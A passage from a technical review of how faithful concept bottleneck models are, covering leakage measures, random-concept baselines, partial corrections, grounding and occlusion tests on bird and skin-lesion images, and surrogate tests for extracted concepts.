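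A linear label head increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the true rule from concepts to label was not linear. The scores became distorted to make up for what the label head couldn't represent. Developers choose linear label heads because the contributions are easy to read, as in the mole example, but this choice can make the scores less trustworthy.

### What a low leakage score can hide

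*Measuring What Matters* reports both measures for four architectures trained to sort artificial robots into two types. The concept set was incomplete because it listed six foot shapes, while the test robots had ten.

| Architecture | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

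These figures come from a single training run, so the small gap between the concept embedding model and ProbCBM may not mean much. The energy-based CBM in the last row learns a function that scores how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together. Until someone corrects a concept, this version predicts the label from the image and not from the concepts. Its concept scores carry little information beyond their names because the label doesn't depend on them. A list of those concepts would therefore not explain the prediction, even though the model looks like the most trustworthy of the four on these figures.

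A low CTL is therefore reassuring only if the model predicts the label through the scores, which the intervention tests check, and if concept accuracy is high. High accuracy is needed because CTL compares amounts of information, not their content. For example, CTL would be zero if the network score responded to a ruler instead of the network and the ruler agreed with the label 70% of the time.

CTL can also overstate leakage. Annotations often record only whether a concept is present, while a pigment network can be faint or pronounced. If pronounced networks are more common in melanomas, an accurate graded score will carry more information about the label than the annotation does, and CTL will count the difference as leakage.

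### Why random concepts can work

The problem is more extreme in post-hoc CBMs. Tapli and colleagues' bottlenecks, built from random letter strings, classified well as long as they had enough scores to preserve the useful information in the image features. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains how few scores may be enough.

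A small example shows the idea. Suppose a frozen network describes each mole with hundreds of numbers, but two underlying quantities, a and b, determine all of them. The original classifier computes a melanoma logit of 2a − b. Someone now inserts two "concepts" with arbitrary weights:

veil = a + 2b

streaks = 3a − b

The names mean nothing, but two equations in two unknowns have a solution, a = (veil + 2 × streaks)/7 and b = (3 × veil − streaks)/7. Substituting these into the original logit gives

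2a − b = (5 × streaks − veil)/7

A linear label head can learn these weights and reproduce the original classifier exactly. Its explanation would be that streaks count strongly for melanoma and the veil counts slightly against it. This describes the label head accurately, but a dermatologist would learn nothing about the mole from it.

The same argument works in general if the feature vectors have d entries but vary in only m independent directions. Each feature vector is then Uz, where U is a fixed matrix and z is a list of m numbers. Random weights P turn the features into K scores, PUz. If K is at least m, the matrix PU almost certainly has a left inverse, which recovers z from the scores. Multiplying z by U gives the original features, and the label head can then apply the original classifier to them.

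Real features probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. If so, the number of random scores needed to preserve distances between images grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d, and undoing the projection may require a nonlinear label head.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this with linear label heads on photographs of birds and everyday objects, and on artificial shapes. As they added random scores, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Post-hoc CBMs with real concept lists did only slightly better than random projections with the same number of scores. The accuracy of a post-hoc CBM is therefore weak evidence for its concept names unless the paper also reports a random baseline of the same size. Some developers limit the number of concepts to guard against leakage, because even random scores can produce high accuracy when there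 are enough of them.

### When concept names don't fit the new images

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose judging the step from features to concept scores separately from the label head. They call this step faithful if its settings θ minimise the expected concept error on the images that the classifier is meant for:

minimise over θ: E[loss(π_θ(f(x)), c)]

Here f(x) is the frozen network's output for image x, π_θ turns it into concept scores, and c is the true concepts.

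This definition differs from Jacovi and Goldberg's because it compares the scores with the truth about the image rather than with how the model reached its label. That makes it closer to concept accuracy than to faithfulness as defined earlier. It is also relative to the frozen features. If they contain no trace of a blue-whitish veil, the best possible veil score will be poor but will still meet the definition.

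A post-hoc CBM can fail this test because its concepts came from a different dataset. A developer might learn "striped" from photographs of fabric and apply it to animals. To estimate the risk, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets of images using their features. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the sets is 2(1 − 2ε). An error rate of 50%, no better than guessing, gives a distance of 0, and one of 10% gives 1.6.

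On the artificial shapes, the correlation between this distance and the loss of concept accuracy on the new images was above 0.9. It was above 0.85 in a comparison between CUB and Broden, a general collection of images labelled with concepts. The method is practical because it needs no concept annotations for the new images. However, it assumes that each concept means the same thing in both datasets, and measuring the distance can't confirm this.

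The other failure arises when a vision-language model, which matches images with text, supplies the concept labels. Random labelling errors do limited damage because they tend to average out in training, but the concept predictor learns systematic ones. For example, if the vision-language model labels an image "boat" whenever it detects water, the predictor will learn to give images of water a high "boat" score. Training on these substitute labels reaches the right solution if the labelling errors are uncorrelated with the network's features. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure both the size of the errors and their correlation with the features, which requires true concept labels for comparison.

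The main experiment used artificial images of single shapes with known colours and textures. It compared an ordinary trained label head with a fixed one that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes and can't adapt to faulty scores. With 36 classes, guessing gives an accuracy of about 3%.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy, trained head | Label accuracy, fixed rule |
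|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, target images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Some of the concepts are badly wrong. We can detect this with the fixed rule but not from the trained label head's accuracy, which is nearly perfect in every row.

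Concept accuracy can also mislead, because most concepts are absent from most of the images. A model that nearly always predicts "absent" can therefore have fairly high concept accuracy and still be useless for classification. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, concept accuracy was 85%, yet the fixed rule did barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the detector often missed these concepts, probably because it was trained on natural images.

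Two of the proposed measures also look doubtful on these results. The average correlation between labelling errors and features was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so this measure ranks best the labels that did worst under the fixed rule. The other measure compares the learned direction for each concept with the true one. It did not separate the good model from the bad ones, giving 0.02 for the model with random noise, whose concepts were 98% accurate, and between 0.02 and 0.05 for the three models with machine-made labels.

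The fixed rule is the most convincing of the four tests, but it requires knowing the correct rule, and nobody knows one for melanoma. The closest substitute is probably a label head trained only on true concept annotations, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training.

Wrong names and leakage are separate problems. The model that learned from true labels on the target images predicted every concept correctly but had the highest value on a published leakage measure (0.56). The model that learned from visually different images had the lowest (0.41), even though about 23% of its concept predictions were wrong.

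### Leakage under intervention

Correcting a leaky score deletes the extra information along with the error, which is how the dermatologist's correction spoiled the diagnosis of the nevus. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a clear case of leakage in a model that sorts news articles by their text and picture. Early in training, the scores for "athletic performance" were highest for sports articles, as expected. But these scores also formed separate groups for food, music and technology articles, although these subjects have little to do with athletics, so the exact score helped to identify the class of an article about cooking.

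They then trained a model, f-CBM, with a penalty on CTL and a non-linear label head, and compared it with three other models on the news articles.

| Model | Label accuracy | CTL | ICL | Effect of correcting concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | 0.005 | Accuracy rises steadily |
| Independent CBM | 97.3% | 0.027 | 0.004 | Rises, levels off, then falls slightly |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | 0.136 | Falls |
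| Label-free CBM | 98.1% | 0.388 | 0.130 | Almost no change |

f-CBM has a low CTL partly because it was trained to, so its response to corrections is better evidence than its CTL. CT-CBM and the label-free model leak about equally but respond differently to corrections, so the leakage measures don't fully predict how a model will respond. Moreau and colleagues attribute the label-free model's flat response to its large concept errors.

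These results call for caution because the "true" concept values used for the corrections were similarity scores from other models and didn't come from people. The paper also reports the same four figures for the independent model on a second dataset, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

*Measuring What Matters* separates the loss of leaked information from the effect of the correction itself by intervening with the model's own answers. For example, it replaces a score of 0.8 with the value for "present" and a score of 0.3 with the value for "absent". The answer for each concept stays the same, so a label head that uses only the answers should be unaffected.

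The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received an intervention.

| Model and concept set | Own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, concepts from the true rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concept embedding model, concepts from the true rule | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Label-free CBM, concepts labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Label-free CBM, concepts written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |

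In the last row, corrections did exactly as much damage as repeating the model's own answers, so the harm seems to come from overwriting the exact scores. Leakage probably explains this, though perhaps not fully, because an intervention on the label-free CBM sets a score to its 5th or 95th percentile, and such extreme values could do some damage by themselves.

The standard CBM's result also affects how to interpret its CTL of 0.052. The benchmark measured that leakage on the incomplete concept set, where the model's own answers also left its accuracy unchanged. The scores contained extra information, but the label head apparently did not use it.

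The benchmark includes a check on Derm7pt, a dataset whose concept annotations it attributes to clinicians. Correcting all seven concepts raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on those annotations from 69.0% to 83.8%. The accuracy of a label-free CBM started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections, and recovered to 68.8% after all seven.

A model that responds well to corrections can still have leakage. Concept embedding models often train with simulated corrections, in which the true concept value selects the "present" or "absent" vector. The model can learn to put more information about the label into whichever vector is correct for that image. A later correction then improves the label prediction partly because it selects the vector with this extra information. Parisini and colleagues call this *alignment leakage*. They found it on CUB and one artificial dataset but not on three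 others, including HAM10K.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

A busy clinician will correct one or two concepts, not all of them. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the expected label loss after the corrections and R_∅ is the loss without any. A positive value means that true corrections made the predictions worse on average.

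Correcting only some of the concepts can make the prediction worse in an individual case, even without leakage. Suppose a nevus has an atypical network but no streaks or veil, and the toy model predicts streaks but no atypical network.

| Concepts corrected | Network | Streaks | Melanoma probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.23 | Nevus |
| Network | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | Melanoma |
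| Network and streaks | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | Nevus |

The two errors partly cancelled out, so correcting only one of them made the predicted label wrong. Correcting every concept at once would not reveal this, because the label is right both before and after the correction.

Verghese and colleagues mainly study models that add a *residual*, a set of unnamed numbers that also feeds into the label head. They found that correcting concepts did more harm when the named concepts were less complete. Training the model to do well after all the concepts had been corrected reduced the harm at that point, but didn't reliably prevent it when only some had been corrected. They then added a penalty for each correction that increases the loss. Together, the two methods substantially reduced the harm from partial correction while preserving concept and label accuracy.

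### Is some leakage necessary?

A strict bottleneck, which prevents leakage, loses accuracy when the concept list omits information that the label depends on. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts covers. When they removed a large share of the concepts from each dataset, the accuracy of a label head trained on the true values of the remaining concepts fell from 99.9% to 84.0% on HAM10K and from 100% to 83.6% on CUB. A better concept predictor can't recover that loss, because the remaining concepts don't contain the missing information.

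Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that models should be allowed to leak in this situation, and that leakage can be *benign* if it leaves corrections effective. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, set out the two conditions for a model with a residual Z:

sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ)

Here X is the image, Y the label, C the true named concepts and Ĉ their predicted scores, and the subscript −i means all the concepts except i. Sufficiency means that the residual contains all the information in the image about the label that the named concepts lack. Localisation means that each named concept's contribution to the label comes through its own score. If the residual also encoded the atypical network, for example, correcting the network score could count the network twice.

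Some experiments support the idea that concept scores carry information their names do not mention. On the robots with missing foot shapes, the concept embedding model in *Measuring What Matters* was 85.8% accurate before any corrections, compared with 77.6% for the standard CBM. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier work in which concept embedding models kept essentially the same accuracy on CUB after losing up to 90% of their concepts.

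But the second result can also be read the opposite way. If removing nine-tenths of the concepts doesn't change accuracy, those concepts can't have contributed much to it, and an explanation that lists them is misleading.

Verghese and colleagues also prove that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. For any amount of harm, they can construct a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, and correcting the concept still causes at least that much harm. The corrected score and the unchanged residual can form a combination that the label head handles badly. Misread concepts can be rare in these cases, because the squared error on each one can be as large as the construction needs. The proof establishes that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It doesn't cover models that satisfy sufficiency exactly, but this exception is little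 help in practice because real models meet the conditions only approximately.

Leaked information may also stop being useful on new kinds of images. In the robot benchmark, the concept embedding model's vectors did contain the foot shape of robots with unfamiliar feet. A simple classifier trained on those robots distinguished pointy from flat feet with 99% accuracy, but one trained only on familiar robots was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The model's own label head was also trained only on familiar robots and made little use of the information. Even with every listed concept corrected, none of the leaky architectures beat an ordinary network.

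Accuracy depends more on leakage in some tasks than in others. On the news articles, which had 195 concepts for four classes, Moreau and colleagues' penalty cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. With so many concepts, the leaked information added little to accuracy. The biopsy model would probably lose much more accuracy.

The deeper disagreement is over the word "benign", which here describes how a model responds when someone corrects a concept. A model could respond well to every correction and still reach most of its diagnoses using information that none of its concepts describe. That may be acceptable if the concepts are mainly meant to let clinicians fix errors, but not if the concept list is supposed to explain the diagnosis. In that case, a separate residual is at least more transparent than a leaky score, because developers can measure how much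 the label depends on it, as Debot and Marra do, and show users that part of the decision relies on unnamed information.

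## Do the concept scores respond to the right part of the image?

Concept annotations usually record whether a concept is present in an image, not where it is. If dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside suspicious moles, the ruler will predict the concept "atypical network" fairly well, and training will favour a concept predictor that responds to the ruler. The predictor's scores could then match the annotations on many images without depending on the pigment network. A concept score is *grounded* if it is driven by the part of the image that shows the concept. Measures of leakage can miss scores that aren't grounded.

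### How a correct score can rest on the wrong pixels

Concepts that tend to occur together make this easy. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, worked out how well a predictor can do without using any pixels that show the concept. Suppose it knows some other concepts perfectly, and these provide s cues, such as "black wings present" or "red belly absent". Each cue occurs in at least a share β of the images, and when it occurs, it gives the right value of the target concept with probability at least 1 − α. Some predictor that uses only these cues then has an error of at most

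α + (1 − β)^s

With ten cues that each occur in 30% of images and are right 95% of the time, the error bound is 0.05 + 0.7^10, or about 0.08. The second term is the chance that no cue occurs. The predictor could therefore get the tail colour right in about 92% of photographs even if the tail were cut out of every one. These numbers are only an illustration, because the second term is exact only if the cues occur independently, and bird features don't.

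Class-level labels, such as CUB's majority-vote annotations, are the extreme case, because anything that identifies the species also predicts every concept.

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of the labels with artificial images of three playing cards. Each concept was a card and each class was a type of poker hand. In one version, every image in a class showed the same three cards, as with class-level labels. In the others, the cards varied within a class. Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in every version.

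They then traced each concept score back to the pixels and measured how much of the positive evidence fell on the correct card. An even spread would give 33%. When the cards varied, the share was between 70% and 80% for most concepts. When the hands were fixed, it was low for most concepts. For example, the two and four of hearts only appeared together, so the model could not learn from the labels which card was which.

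The results on chest x-rays were less clear. Furby and colleagues built class-level versions of the data by keeping only images with the most common combination of findings, and the models trained on them used much the same region for every finding. Models trained on the original per-image labels gave more distinct maps, but at best just under 40% of the positive evidence fell inside radiologists' outlines. The class-level models even did better on "lung opacity", perhaps because a model that uses one region for everything will be right about whichever finding is in that region. The class-level models also had far fewer training images, which could account for some of the difference.

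### Two tests of grounding

A *localisation* test checks whether a concept score peaks near the annotated part, which requires a map of where the score came from. Some models score each patch of the image separately, so their maps are exact. For ordinary networks, researchers estimate the map with a saliency method such as Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each region contributed. If an estimated map peaks in the wrong place, the saliency method may be at fault instead of the model. Agreement with a region that a clinician marked can also be a sign of plausibility, but it is evidence of grounding only if the map accurately shows which regions affected the score.

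An *occlusion* test hides the part of the image that shows the concept and checks whether the score falls by more than it does when a control mask hides a different part. Suppose the toy model gives a mole a score of 0.80 for atypical pigment network. Blurring the network lowers the score to 0.74, and blurring an equally large patch of ordinary skin lowers it to 0.75. The drops are 0.06 and 0.05, so only 0.01 is specific to the network. Without the control, the full drop of 0.06 would be attributed to the network, although most of it is a response to blur.

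Occlusion needs no saliency method and works on any model. However, a photograph with a black or blurred patch is unlike the training images, so the model may respond to the patch itself.

### Early evidence

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reported the first results, which were example saliency maps from bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, so pressure from the label loss can't be the only cause. However, existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, as the paper notes.

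Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a benchmark for this on CUB, which labels the positions of 15 body parts. They drew a box 90 pixels wide around the peak of each concept's map and counted how often it contained the right part. Standard CBMs scored between 11.7% and 26.2% across eight network architectures. On the 224-pixel images usual for these networks, the box covers about 16% of the image, so the lowest scores are no better than those of a randomly placed box.

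In their occlusion example, a standard CBM predicted "grey forehead" with a probability of 86.4% on the original image and 82.7% with the bird's head removed.

The paper's own model compares small regions of the feature map with learned vectors for parts of the bird, and scored between 42.4% and 70.5%. These scores are not fully comparable with those of the older models, because its maps come from the model itself while theirs come from a saliency method. But hiding the relevant parts reduced its concept accuracy more than it reduced that of a simpler version without the extra alignment training, which supports the claim that the training improved grounding.

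Raman and colleagues added the control mask. They measured the average change in a concept score after hiding either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept.

| Model and images | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Standard CBM, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
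| Standard CBM, artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model, artificial shapes | 0.380 | 0.355 |

On birds, the concept scores were almost the same whichever part was hidden. In one example, masking the tail left the predicted tail colour unchanged. This could be a reasonable inference, since a birdwatcher who recognises the species from its head also knows what colour the tail should be. But the explanation then lists "red tail" as a reason for the species, when the model actually inferred the tail colour from the species.

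The standard CBM did much better on the artificial shapes, where each shape appears independently of the others. But when Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging change to the pixels *outside* a shape's region, they could move its score by the full range from 0 to 1. An occlusion test therefore shows that a score depends on the right region, but not that it depends only on that region. Deeper networks were generally more vulnerable to these changes. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made scores more stable on ordinary images.

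### The CUB audit

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how bird models reach accuracies above 70% if their concept scores depend as little on the concepts as these tests suggest.

The class-level labels agree with the original per-image annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only annotations the crowdworkers were sure of raises this to about 84%, so guesswork explains little of the mismatch. In nearly two-thirds of the conflicts, the crowdworker saw a concept in the photograph that the class-level label marks as absent.

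A concept predictor that reproduced the per-image annotations perfectly would thus have a concept accuracy of 82% against the class-level labels. The standard CBM and the concept embedding model both reach about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracies well above 82% must come from recognising the species. This probably explains most of the gap, but the per-image annotations also contain mistakes. Where the majority vote corrects a crowdworker's error, a model that correctly predicts the concept from the photograph will agree with the vote, so a model could score somewhat above 82% without recognising the species.

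Saralajew and colleagues next measured how well the concepts identify the species on their own, by training classifiers on the per-image annotations without the images. The best one, a small neural network, reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing among the 200 species. The concepts are therefore informative, but this accuracy is far below what published models report. The researchers treat this *concept-only reference accuracy* as a rough guide rather than an upper limit, because the annotations are noisy and less detailed than the images. For example, an annotation records only whether a wing is red, while an image can show how red it is.

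#### Accuracy that bypasses the scores

A model can exceed the reference if its label head gets information from outside the concept scores. To test for this, Saralajew and colleagues trained a new linear classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the species from the model's concept scores alone. The *bypass gap* is the model's accuracy minus the probe's.

| Model | Concept labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Bypass gap | Probe on yes/no scores |
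|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | Per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 | 38.8% |
| Standard CBM | Per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model | Class level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 | 69.5% |
| Standard CBM | Class level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 | 68.5% |

With per-image labels, the concept embedding model loses 15.3 points when only its scores are available. A probe on its concept vectors gets 68.6%, which recovers the whole loss, so the missing information is in the vectors, where a user who reads only the list of scores can't see it.

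A standard CBM is designed to predict labels only from its concept scores, so its small gap probably reflects differences in how the probe and the model's own label head learned. Saralajew and colleagues accept that these differences explain part of the gap. If training differences alone can produce a gap of 3.6 points, the concept embedding model's 7.2-point gap under class-level labels is weaker evidence than its 15.3-point gap under per-image labels.

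The last column gives the probe's accuracy when each score is rounded to "present" or "absent", a common remedy for leakage. Under class-level labels, rounding makes almost no difference, because the list of concepts that the model predicts is already enough to identify most species. Under per-image labels, the probe still reaches 52.1% using the standard CBM's rounded scores, well above the 37.5% it reaches using the true annotations. Some of that excess could be legitimate, since a model trained on thousands of photographs may be more consistent than a single crowdworker.

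#### Shrinking the visible patch

Information about the species can also enter the concept scores themselves. To find out how, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that score each concept separately at every position in the image and keep the highest score. The models differed in how much of the image could affect the score at each position. The researchers trained the models only on class-level concept labels, then used a probe to predict the species.

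| Patch behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The images are 224 pixels wide, so the 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the picture. Limiting each score to such a patch lowers species accuracy by 29 points. Saralajew and colleagues infer that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside the patch.

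However, some of the lost accuracy had come from legitimate information. A 9-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a wing or a pattern of stripes, so the concept scores get worse. Saralajew and colleagues also point out that they didn't test every combination of design choices, and that changing the network may alter more than the patch size. They offer the series as evidence of where the information enters, not as an exact breakdown of a CBM's accuracy.

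They note that 43% is close to the concept-only reference of 37.5%, but the match depends partly on the choice of labels. The 43% comes from a 33-pixel model trained on class-level labels, while the reference uses per-image labels. The same model trained on per-image labels gets 25%.

When the 33-pixel model was trained jointly on species and concepts, the label loss made its concept scores more predictive of the species, raising the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. A separate experiment on a standard CBM removed the effect of the overall size of the feature and weight vectors, leaving only their direction. Concept accuracy barely changed (82.8% to 81.6%), but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

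#### The head stands in for the rest of the bird

Each score in the 33-pixel model comes from one known patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could test localisation without a saliency method. They counted how often the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the right body part, using only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted.

| Part that the concept describes | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
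|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

Under class-level labels, the model mostly predicts body, wing and tail concepts from the head. The head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines every label. Per-image labels reduce this reliance on the head, but localization remains poor for tails and legs, perhaps because they are small and near the edge of the bird.

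A stricter test used pairs of concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail. The patch was closer to the correct part 52% of the time with class-level labels and 57% with per-image labels, where chance is 50%. Restricting the patch size therefore makes it easier to check which part a score responds to, but doesn't ensure that it's the right one.

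For the occlusion test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that each concept describes and compared the effect with blurring a random area or an unrelated part. Both models in this test had class-level labels.

| Model | Drop in concept score | Excess over random mask | Excess over unrelated part | Species labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33-pixel model | 0.437 | 0.355 | 0.153 | 29.1% |
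| Concept embedding model | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 19.4% |

Blurring the named part barely changed the concept embedding model's scores, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. This can happen because the label head receives vectors computed from the image, and these can change while the scores stay the same. Comparing the concept scores before and after the blur would therefore reveal almost nothing to explain the new label. A random blur can also change labels, so this result doesn't show that the label depended specifically on the named part.

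The 33-pixel model responds much more strongly, but often to the wrong part. Its scores fell by an average of 0.755 when the blur covered the head and 0.135 when it covered other parts.

Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing the two rows directly. The models use different networks, only the 33-pixel model gets photographs cropped around the bird, and the tests cover different sets of image–concept pairs (69,228 and 25,994). The scales differ too, with scores from −1 to 1 in the first row and probabilities from 0 to 1 in the second. Comparing results with the control masks within each row is safer.

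Even that comparison can understate changes in the logits, because probabilities flatten out near 1. If a concept's logit falls from 8 to 4, its probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. The concept embedding model's small drops in probability may therefore correspond to larger changes in the logits. But users see the probabilities, so the scores are still uninformative to them.

Poor grounding should also make corrections less reliable. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species, the label head learns to use it as evidence of the species, but a person who corrects it after examining the beak supplies information about the beak. The audit doesn't test corrections, so this is a prediction. Its results also come from a single dataset with unusually noisy labels.

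### Models that tie concepts to regions

Several recent models are designed to tie each concept score to the right part of the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds on label-free CBMs, which use other AI models instead of human annotators to supply the concepts. It cuts the image into patches and uses CLIP to estimate which concepts each patch shows. A training penalty then pushes each concept score to depend on the matching patches.

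In bird images, blacking out a concept's region left 79% of its score, compared with 87% and 90% for two earlier label-free models. In photographs of skin disease, where the test blacked out the whole lesion, 66% remained, compared with 81% and 89%. The improvement is consistent, but most of the score for a skin feature still comes from something other than the lesion. The test also has no control mask, so some of the drop may be a response to the blacked-out area itself.

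VLG-CBM, one of the earlier models, uses bounding boxes from an object detector during training. It had the higher figure on both datasets, and its maps matched the annotated regions worst. The boxes help establish that a concept is present, but this evidently doesn't force the model to use the pixels inside them.

Other designs restrict what the concept predictor can use. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each concept to one of the bird's body parts in advance and predicts it through attention to that part. The prediction may still depend on the rest of the bird, because in a deep network the features at the wing's position can already contain information from the head.

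*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by cutting the image into parts and passing each part to the network with the rest of the image masked. The model matches each part to the most similar of its learned example images, called *prototypes*, and looks up that prototype's concepts in a table. "Red" then means "looks like prototype 1 or prototype 2", and a user can inspect, relabel or delete the prototypes. The masking guarantees that pixels outside a part don't affect that part's concept prediction. But the usefulness of this guarantee depends on the segmentation, and Saralajew and colleagues note that on CUB the model uses no segmentation and treats the whole image as one part.

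Medical papers have been slower to measure grounding. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) locate a concept by generating versions of an image with more or less of that concept and marking the pixels that change. They report more precise localisation than earlier models on skin lesions and chest x-rays, but they support this only with example maps. They give no localisation score, even though their skin dataset includes marked regions for the concepts.

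*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that diagnoses chest x-rays by comparing each patch with prototypes of concepts taken from training images. For tuberculosis, the strongest point of the most influential concept's map fell inside the box marking the disease in 60.9% of cases, compared with 55.1% for a standard CBM.

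They then asked a doctor to look through the prototypes and discard any that showed something irrelevant. Removing 14 of the 1,400 raised the figure to 79.5%, while the model's F1 score for diagnosis fell slightly, from 94.4% to 94.0%. Huy and colleagues suggest that the original model got some of its accuracy from shortcuts. The boxes mark the disease, not the individual concepts, so a hit shows that the model used the diseased area, but not that it detected the named concept there.

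## How is faithfulness measured when concepts are extracted from an already trained network?

Most image classifiers have no concept scores to test. A hospital that already uses one may want to explain its decisions without replacing it, so researchers look for concepts in the network's internal features. The classifier stays as it was, and the explanation only approximates it. (Post-hoc CBMs also start from a trained network, but they replace its final step, so their explanations describe a different model.)

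A typical method collects the features that the network computes for many image patches from one class and groups similar ones. Each group gives a direction in feature space, called a *concept activation vector*, which yields concept scores as in a post-hoc CBM. A separate calculation determines how important each concept is for the class. Nobody names the concepts in advance, so users infer what each one represents, such as fur, from the patches that score highest.

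Extracted concepts without names have no annotations to compare their scores with, so researchers can't use the concept-error test that Schmalwasser and colleagues proposed for post-hoc CBMs. Researchers can still test whether the concepts account for the classifier's output.

### Surrogates

One way to do this is with a *surrogate*, a function that computes the class outputs from the explanation alone. If E(x) is the explanation for image x, s the surrogate and φ the classifier, then

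unfaithfulness = average over images of d(φ(x), s(E(x)))

where d measures the difference between two sets of outputs. The result depends heavily on the choice of s and d. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that earlier papers reported too much faithfulness because they used overly complex surrogates, or deletion tests that don't measure faithfulness at all.

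ConceptSHAP, one of the earlier methods, trains a small network to turn concept scores back into features, then passes these features through the classifier's own final layer. This network had about a million parameters in Kumar and Ahuja's experiments, so a correct label may be due to those parameters rather than the concepts. ICE also rebuilds the features, but without training anything extra. However, its surrogate doesn't use the concepts' importances, so they could be badly wrong without affecting the faithfulness score. A user looking at five concepts and their importances couldn't do either calculation.

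Rebuilding a network's features accurately doesn't guarantee the same predictions. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) used concepts from a method called CRAFT to rebuild the features of images that a network had classified correctly. From the rebuilt features, the network recognised only 40% of the trains. For English springer spaniels it kept the right top class, but the probabilities of the other classes shifted considerably. Small errors in the features can change the predictions a lot if they lie in a direction that the final layer weights heavily. The method proposed in *FACE* therefore penalises differences in the predicted probabilities while it searches for concepts. On ImageNet photographs, it rebuilt a ResNet-34's features less accurately than ICE did (an error of 0.497 compared with 0.296) but matched the predictions better.

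### Why deletion is a poor test

A deletion test resembles the comprehensiveness test for bottlenecks, but it removes concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and records the drop in accuracy after each removal. A steep drop supposedly means the explanation is faithful.

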